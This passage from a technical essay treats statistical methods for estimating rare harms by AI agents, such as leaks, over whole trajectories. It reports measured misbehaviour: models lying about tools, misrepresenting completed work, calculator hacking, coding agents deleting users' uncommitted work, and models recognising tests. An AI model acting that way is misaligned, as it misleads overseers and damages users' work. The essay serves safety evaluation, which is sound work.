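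Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert gets into, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over a horizon of $T$ steps, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound has two factors of $T$ because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where it could get every remaining step wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight. They cite a sequence-prediction example in which 100 steps with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 produce about 0.05 mistakes per run, fifty times the 0.001 found by multiplying the number of steps by the error rate.

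A trajectory rate behaves better than this, because it counts a run with fifty leaks once. Take an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, and start the learner alongside. Until they first disagree they share every prefix, so by the union bound the chance that they ever disagree is at most $T\varepsilon$. Even if every disagreement ended in harm,

$$R_{\text{learner}} \le R_{\text{expert}} + T\varepsilon.$$

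$\varepsilon$ has to include disagreements that cause no immediate harm. In the wrong-address example, an expert who never slips disagrees with the agent at about 1 call in 1,000. The bound is then roughly 10%, which is above the true 3.5%. A tester who looked only for leaks would use 1 in a million for $\varepsilon$ and get 1 in 10,000, which is too low to be a valid bound.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the situations that resulted, and those answers are added to the training data. When $\varepsilon$ is measured on the situations the learner itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost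 grows at most in proportion to $T$. If not, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with $T^2$.

For a long time it seemed that avoiding the square required this kind of live access to the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recordings alone can be enough. The older analysis first bounds the error per step and then multiplies by the horizon. But language models train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to the recorded action. Summed over a trajectory, the loss measures how well the model predicts the whole sequence of actions, so it controls whole-trajectory error directly. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, and $n$ recorded trajectories, the learner's shortfall is at most

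$$\frac{8B\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $B$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. For a yes/no harm event $B$ is 1, and the horizon drops out altogether. If every step can earn up to 1, $B$ equals $T$ and the growth is linear.

The proof relies on the fact that the probability of the learner and expert disagreeing somewhere in a trajectory is the same whichever of them is in control. This is again because they share every prefix until the first disagreement. Error measured on the expert's trajectories therefore applies unchanged to the learner's own.

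Foster and colleagues' result requires that the candidates include the expert and that the model use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the model had separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the horizon. Learning is slower when the expert sometimes chooses at random, as human writers presumably do, and with a reward at every step the number of trajectories required can again grow with the square of the horizon. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, error did not increase significantly with longer runs. Error did increase with length in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, probably because longer sequences need a more complex model.

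The theorem explains how error scales, but it requires far too much data to be the basis for a release decision. For a small model with a billion one-byte parameters, $|\Pi|$ is $256^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 44 trillion recorded trajectories.

Real language models also break the first condition, since no network reproduces human writing exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove that, in this case, a model trained with any objective in the style of next-token prediction can do worse than the best model in its class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length. Other methods could avoid this with unlimited computing time. Foster and colleagues have therefore shown that error need not grow with the square of sequence length, but they have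 not shown that it stops growing with length in the language models people use.

The total risk also depends heavily on whether the environment damps a mistake or preserves it. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) studies controllers, such as those in robots, for which small deviations in action are unavoidable. Under one of its stability conditions, the effect of each deviation shrinks by a constant factor at every later step. An office agent has something like this stability if it looks up addresses afresh before each email, but not if it relies on its own notes.

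### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a language model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half its runs contained a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by that point.

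Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy dropped because the conversation was getting longer or because the model's earlier answers contained errors. They rewrote those answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was below its starting level, so length had an effect. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided the effect of length but still showed self-conditioning.

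Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for continuing a text plausibly. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns also helped a great deal, but this works only when the model needs nothing from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their previous totals gave mixed results.

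However, written reasoning does not fully protect a model from earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult questions, with or without a wrong draft solution in the prompt, and told them to check the draft before answering. On selected problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy changed little on those problems (88.8% to 88.1%) but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 set. Most open models did substantially worse even when told the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle where solutions can be compared as trees, the models' new attempts also resembled the wrong draft in structure.

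The two studies may disagree because the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' study were given only wrong totals, which they could ignore, while the models in Cheng and colleagues' study were given a complete wrong argument and told to engage with it. An agent's history usually contains both kinds of error. The newest models in either study date from late 2025, and the strongest models showed much smaller drops than the rest, so current models may do better.

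Mistakes in the context often recur in later steps. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models saw wrong answers to hard science questions in the context, more than 75% of their own wrong answers repeated one they had seen. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small models repeated a tool call that had just failed, token for token, on 19% of test items, though they produced that call on none of the items before the failure.

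Repetition increases the number of errors more than it increases the share of runs with any error. A rough formula in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes this easy to see. Let $\bar q$ be the chance of failure at a step when everything before it went well, and let $c$ describe how strongly earlier failures carry over. Then the overall chance of failure at step $t$ is

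$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j = \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

The paper offers this as an intuition and does not estimate $c$. With $\bar q$ at 1 in 100,000 and $c$ at 0.05, the chance of failure at step 100 is about 125 times what it was at the start, and the expected number of failures per run is 0.026 instead of 0.001. The share of runs with at least one failure is still 1 in 1,000, because a run's first failure has no earlier failures to raise its probability.

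So if leaks only led to more leaks, self-conditioning would not affect the trajectory rate. It does affect the rate when smaller mistakes, which do not count as harm, make the harm more likely, as the wrong address did. None of these experiments tested that link. They counted wrong sums, wrong answers and failed calls, and we don't know how often such mistakes lead to something like a leak. The closest evidence comes from Sinha and colleagues, who read failed agent runs and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. These were failures to complete ordinary tasks, and labelling them took a lot of judgement.

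An agent with long-term memory can carry its mistakes into later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies agents that store lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. It finds associations between earlier lessons and new ones that are consistent with the same error reappearing. A wrong address that the office agent noted on Monday could therefore still cause leaks on Friday, and the company could no longer treat its 1,000 daily tasks as independent.

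### When agents recover

Agents also notice and fix mistakes, but the wrong-address example did not include this. Neither did the Markov chain fitted to the SAFETYDRIFT traces, in which a run never returns to a lower risk level. If the agent has a 1 in 5 chance of finding and correcting the wrong address after each call in the bad state, the share of tasks that leak falls from 3.5% to about 0.5%. That is still more than 40 times the rate predicted from fresh-context tests.

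Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browse the web and operate desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors identified (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. They recovered from 55% of errors in desktop-style tasks and 33% in web tasks, though different models performed the two sets. In 172 cases the agent recovered without showing that it had recognised the error, so a tester who looks only for explicit corrections would underestimate recovery.

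Duan and colleagues also found that agents that had already recovered from one error were better at recovering from later errors of the same type. This conflicts with self-conditioning, but a history with both the mistake and its correction may well have a different effect from one with only the mistake. Some tasks may also make certain types of error easy to fix.

*ReflectPO* (2026) reports a much lower recovery rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on multi-turn tool-use tasks. The model made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and it later recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps. An automatic judge identified both the errors and the recoveries, whereas Duan and colleagues used human-checked labels, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough that one agent's recovery rate is weak evidence about another's.

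Better models do not necessarily fix a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest of the three models, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. A strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to fix because it has already got the easy questions right, though the survey calls the result counter-intuitive. The models are now old, but the comparison illustrates that the rate of making errors and the rate of correcting them are separate quantities, and the rate for a whole trajectory depends on both.

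Recovery lowers the trajectory rate only if it comes before the harm. An agent that notices a wrong address while drafting an email prevents a leak. If it notices just after sending the email and apologizes to the supplier, it may limit the damage, but the task still counts as a leak. Studies of task completion credit the agent with a recovery in both cases, as long as it finishes the work. Their recovery rates are therefore likely to be too high for harms that nobody can undo.

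## Running whole trajectories and counting the harms

A tester can avoid adding up step risks by using direct sampling, which means running the office agent on complete tasks and counting the runs that contain a leak. If $X$ of $n$ runs of the unchanged model are harmful, the estimated trajectory rate is $X/n$. The agent may slip, recover or repeat a mistake along the way, but each run is counted only as harmful or not, so the tester doesn't have to model how one step affects the next. The estimate is right on average if the tasks, users and tools resemble those in deployment and the judge is accurate, but the method can require many runs.

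### How many runs

If the runs are independent and the true rate is $R$, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $R$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{nR}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nR}}.$$

Since $nR$ is the expected number of harmful runs, precision depends on how many harmful runs the tester sees. The relative error is 10% with a hundred harmful runs and 32% with ten. The office agent leaks in about 1 task in 1,000, so seeing a hundred leaks takes about 100,000 tasks. For an agent that leaks a hundredth as often, it takes 10 million tasks.

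When there are only a few harms, a standard error is a poor guide because the uncertainty is lopsided. The Clopper–Pearson interval handles this case exactly. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful answers to a fixed prompt, and it works equally well for whole trajectories. After $x$ harms in $n$ runs, the 95% limits $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ solve

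$$\Pr(X\ge x \mid R=\underline{p})=0.025, \qquad \Pr(X\le x \mid R=\overline{p})=0.025.$$

Here $X$, the number of harms in $n$ independent runs, follows a binomial distribution.

If the true rate were at the lower limit, a count of $x$ or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, a count of $x$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Three leaks in 3,000 tasks give an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and an interval from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340, a fourteenfold range.

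With no harms at all, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit is of interest. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-R)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\overline{R} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. (Nazeri and colleagues keep the 2.5% tail even when there are no harms, which gives about $3.7/n$.)

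The company therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a leak to put a 95% upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the leak rate. That is as many tasks as it handles in 300 days. If one run leaks, it needs about 474,000 runs for the same limit. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because extending the test after every leak until the limit looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

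An agent that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true leak rate is 1 in 200,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a leak. To pass reliably, a company needs either an agent far safer than its target or a much longer test that allows a few leaks.

### What testing alone cannot establish

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system that must have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy, an engineer would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

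Their argument has an exception that matters for language models. Testing takes much less time if a system handles few inputs in normal use and testers can run those inputs much faster. For a system that receives one input a month and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take 16 days. They dismiss this case as irrelevant to flight control, but an office agent is closer to it, because copies of a model are easy to run side by side. If a task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies would finish 300,000 tasks in 50 hours, so a developer that can pay for the computing and the judging could test for a limit of 1 in 100,000. Testing for a limit of 1 in a billion would take the same copies 57 years. A developer whose agents handle a million tasks a day might want that lower limit for the worst harms, because even at that rate it should expect one about every three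 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what a clean test implies about the future. They start from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a failure-free period of length $t_0$, the probability of a further failure-free period of length $t$ is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half. After 300 days' worth of clean tasks, the company therefore has even odds of getting through the next 300 days without a leak, which is much less reassuring than "95% confidence" sounds.

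A tester with good reason to believe beforehand that the agent is safe can conclude more, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours already. A developer's record does not justify a belief that strong. If all $n$ earlier products met their targets, and the tester began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next product will meet its target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five safe models, the sixth has a 6 in 7 chance of being safe, assuming it is similar to the others.

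When a test uncovers a leak, the company will naturally change the agent's instructions or retrain the model, which means the earlier clean runs tested a different system from the one now in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. Even successful fixes bring diminishing returns, because testing finds the most frequent faults first. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

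Multiplying an agent's leak rate by a filter's miss rate gives the rate of completed leaks only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the agent tries to leak data in 1 task in 1,000 and the company's mail filter misses 1 leak in 1,000 in separate tests. If the failures are independent, 1 task in a million ends in a completed leak. But if the agent's typical leak is a harmless-looking file named "summary", which the filter tends to miss, the rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli object to the same assumption of independence in systems that run several versions of a program and take a vote. They cite an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which simultaneous failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. They also note that showing independence at very low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring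 the combined rate directly.

Direct sampling is still useful for the office agent. About 3,000 runs without a leak would support a claim of less than 1 leak per 1,000 tasks, and running that many takes little compute.

### When runs resemble one another

The calculations so far require independent runs, each on a newly drawn task. Realistic tasks take work to build, so testers often write a few hundred and run each one many times. If some tasks are riskier than others, runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

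The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, define it as

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task. If a tester makes $N$ runs in total, with $m$ runs of each task, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

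independent runs. With a correlation of 0.2:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 992 |

The last row takes ten times as many runs as the one above it and adds almost nothing. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that repeated runs of one task are worth at most $1/\rho$ independent runs, which is five when $\rho = 0.2$. The same limit applies to repeated judging. In that study's data, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

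For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. When they ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. Those figures are for answering questions correctly, and the correlation for a rare harm could be quite different.

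Suppose the agent can leak on only a small share of tasks, and on each of those it leaks with probability $r$ per run. The correlation between two runs of the same task is then approximately $r$, so a correlation of 0.2 describes an agent that leaks in about one in five runs of a dangerous task. In the earlier example of the corrupted mailing list, the agent almost always leaks on the affected tasks, so the correlation is close to 1 and repeating a task adds almost no information.

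A test that finds no harm can't show how strongly the outcomes of repeated runs of the same task are correlated. Suppose a tester runs each of 200 tasks 50 times and sees no harm in any of the 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm per run at about 1 in 3,300. If the correlation is 0.2, the limit is about 1 in 310, and if every run of a task has the same outcome, it is 1 in 67. A cautious tester would report 1 in 67, which counts each task as one observation. If only 1 task in 10,000 is dangerous, a set of 200 has a 98% chance of containing no dangerous tasks, and repeating the same tasks doesn't change that.

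The usual statistical corrections are little help when harms are this rare. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. But if no harms occur, every score equals the average, so the standard error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) instead gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. This still produces an interval when no harms occur, but the interval then depends heavily on the tester's assumptions about how much success rates vary between tasks.

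Runs of different tasks can also be correlated. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents in 1,639 software repositories. They counted an episode of misalignment whenever a developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent had done. Sessions had such an episode 51.9% of the time when the previous session in the same repository had one, and 33.6% of the time when it didn't. If the overall rate is steady, the correlation between neighbouring sessions equals the difference between those percentages, about 0.18.

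If all sessions in a repository were that strongly correlated, with about 13 sessions in each, the 20,574 sessions would provide as much information as about 6,600 independent ones. They would provide more if the correlation fades quickly, and less if a few repositories supplied most of the sessions. The agent's memory may contribute little to the correlation, since a confusing codebase or a demanding developer would produce the same pattern, but the cause doesn't affect this calculation. A company that tests its agent for a month in one department has much less evidence than it would get from the same number of independent tasks.

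The same data contain one of the few counts of serious damage by agents in everyday use. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 11, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work while rewriting a project's history. That is about 1 per 1,900 sessions. If the sessions are independent, the exact interval runs from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 1,000, but this accounts only for chance variation. The automatic judge's severity labels matched those of human experts in 64% of a checked sample. It labelled the damage in another 1,361 episodes as easy to reverse, so a few wrong labels among those could change the count of 11 considerably. The count also omits any damage that developers didn't mention in the chat.

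### Runs that end too soon

Some runs stop before the task is finished because they reach a limit on time, money or steps. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each scientific task, and runs that used up their time received no score. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each query after 120 seconds and counted timeouts as wrong answers. These rules make sense for measuring ability but not for measuring harm, because a run that had not leaked anything when it stopped might have done so later.

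If the deployed agent has the same time limit, a run stopped by that limit is complete, and it counts as clean unless the half-finished work is itself harmful. Wiedmann and colleagues treat the time limit as part of the agent's configuration, along with the model and the instructions.

If the limit exists only in the test, the tester never sees the later steps, where the risk may be highest. The earlier example of an agent that sometimes records a wrong address and keeps using it shows the effect. Its leak rate is 3.5% over 100 calls but only about 1.0% over the first 50. A tester who stopped every run halfway would miss more than two-thirds of the leaks.

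Where only some runs are cut off, the tester can use each run for as long as it lasted. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs leak within the first 50 calls. The time limit then stops 4,980 of the remaining runs, and 30 of the 5,000 that continue leak later. Counting the interrupted runs as clean gives a rate of 0.5%, and leaving them out gives 1.0%. The better calculation multiplies the chances of staying clean in each half, as in the exact formula for step hazards:

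$$1-\left(1-\frac{20}{10{,}000}\right)\left(1-\frac{30}{5{,}000}\right)\approx 0.8\%.$$

Medical statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier method. It assumes that the interrupted runs would have leaked as often as the others, which is doubtful if an agent that has lost track of its task also tends to be slow. In that case 0.8% is too low, and the only real fix is to raise the limit and let those runs finish. A test report should at least give the number and length of the runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on medical treatments, similarly asks of trials that found no harm how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

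### Replaying real conversations

Even a large number of runs will give the right rate only if the tasks resemble those the agent will face. The most thoroughly tested way to get such tasks is Deployment Simulation, the OpenAI method that produced the poor forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues sample conversations uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic and have the new model continue them. An automated audit searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and then a grading model with fixed instructions counts each kind. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real traffic, so OpenAI can check its forecasts.

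The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 categories. Eleven of these concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern conduct such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. It then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the production counts. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, although they came after launch. A selection of them shows how widely the accuracy varied:

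| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. When the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of 13 right.

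However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in 9, and its average score was no better. It did have a smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. These categories matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

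The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall sixfold, but the rate in production tripled. Chance explains very little of this error, so simulating more conversations would have made the forecast more precise without correcting it. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, roughly the number in the study's GPT-5.2 data, then the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 represents about three cases. The exact interval for three cases ends at about 4.4 per 100,000, which is an eighth of the rate in production.

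To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(A\to B)$ for the misbehaviour rate when model $A$ continues conversations that users had with model $B$, and $r(A)$ for the rate when $A$ is in production. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prefix error, which comes from using conversations from the older model. The second is the environment error, which comes from differences between the simulation and the real product. The two can partly cancel when one raises the forecast and the other lowers it. The largest prefix error was the factor of about 2.5 given earlier, so most of the error in the worst forecasts comes from the environment.

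This is further evidence that replaying an older model's history distorts forecasts only modestly in ordinary chat, though it is much weaker evidence about agents. In production, the rate of misbehaviour in the typical category also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt (the product's standing instructions) may explain some of this.

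Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify recordings of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for each type of conventional test. They also found remarks about being tested for alignment in the model's written reasoning in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of production conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A leak rate of zero from a hand-written test is therefore weak evidence if the model could tell that it was a test, and the rule of three does not correct for this.

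Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the production rates. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents as for the rest, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats without tools.

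### Simulating the tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the tools have to respond. The mailbox the office agent searched last Tuesday has changed since then, and connecting an untested model to the live mailbox could cause a real leak. Williams and colleagues avoid both problems by having a second language model write the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulator.

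To judge realism, they showed another model two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model would pick a perfect simulation half the time, but it picked the unaided simulator's version only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the record of what happened in the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. Together, these raised the figure to 49.5%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with this simulator, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones.

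This is impressive, but a test of average realism reveals little about rare events. Suppose all the office agent's leaks come from the corrupted mailing list, which appears in 1 task in 10,000, and the simulator always produces an uncorrupted one instead. The real and simulated sessions would differ in only 1 comparison in 10,000, too few to affect a score of 49.5%, yet the simulated leak rate would be zero. Williams and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem. They note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, and they give the simulator the original session partly so that it can reproduce those failures. The original session is less useful once the new model departs from it, which is when new kinds of harm seem most likely.

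### More turns and rarer failures

OpenAI's early finding that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement is hard to interpret, because the graders in the main study labelled only the final turn of real conversations too. If a harm develops over five turns and no single turn looks bad, both the forecast and the production count would miss it, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

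Regenerating a single turn can still cover an agent's whole trajectory, because one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. This is the case when an employee gives the office agent a task and waits for the result. If the employee steps in halfway, one turn covers only part of the trajectory.

Simulating those interventions requires a model to play the user, and that model's behaviour could greatly change the harm rate. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 1,504 episodes of misalignment had a visible resolution. The agent corrected the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% of them and without prompting in only 3.0%. A simulated user who never objects would remove most of these corrections, and one who checks every detail would catch leaks that a busy employee would miss. Testers could compare simulated and real users in the same way as simulated and real tools,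 but this comparison would also tend to miss unusual behaviour.

The number of conversations also limits the method. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about one in ten, and a single case would be easy to overlook. For the roughly 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 230,000 for a harm that the grader always recognises. Finding an unfamiliar kind of harm takes more data. The team assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten examples, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, so the lowest rate it could rule out was about 1 in 35,000.

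Replaying more old conversations also cannot show what a model will do with abilities its predecessor lacked. For rare failures that old conversations can trigger, Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias.

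## Sampling from a more harmful model and correcting for it

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Williams and colleagues would use it to choose which old conversations to replay, but a tester can also apply it to the model itself. The tester runs an altered version of the office agent that leaks far more often than the real one, then scales down the weight of each leak to match how likely it would have been in real use. Where the method works, it can measure harms that direct sampling would almost never find, but it becomes much harder to use as runs get longer.

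### How the correction works

Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories under the real agent, and $Q$ the distribution when an altered model, called the proposal model, takes its place. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(\tau)$ leaves the trajectory rate unchanged:

$$R=\sum_\tau P(\tau)H(\tau)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\,H(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[w(\tau)H(\tau)\right],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

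The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. The tester draws $n$ trajectories from the proposal model, multiplies each harm by its weight, and averages over all $n$ runs:

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,H(\tau_i).$$

Suppose the altered agent leaks in half its runs, and every leaking trajectory is 500 times as likely under the altered agent as under the real one. Each leak then has a weight of 1/500. If 50 of 100 runs leak, the estimate is 0.001, which matches the true rate of 1 in 1,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs to be as precise.

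The estimate is right on average only if the proposal model can produce every harmful trajectory that the real agent can, meaning $Q(\tau) > 0$ wherever $P(\tau)H(\tau) > 0$. Language models normally give every token some probability, but some software discards the least likely tokens before each draw. If the proposal model runs this way, it may never produce a token that begins a leak the real agent could produce. The tester must also calculate $P$ with the settings used in deployment, including the temperature.

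*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) explains that the ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the harmful cases, $Q^*(\tau)=P(\tau)H(\tau)/R$. Every sample from it is harmful and has weight exactly $R$, so one sample gives the answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because the formula contains $R$, the quantity being estimated, but it shows that a good proposal should raise the probability of every harmful trajectory by about the same factor.

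Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the cost of missing that ideal. If the proposal model does harm in a fraction $r$ of its runs, then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)}{R^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the weights among the proposal's harmful runs, divided by the square of their average. Altering the model more strongly usually raises $r$, which helps, but it also tends to make the weights more uneven, which can hurt far more.

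### One token, random inputs

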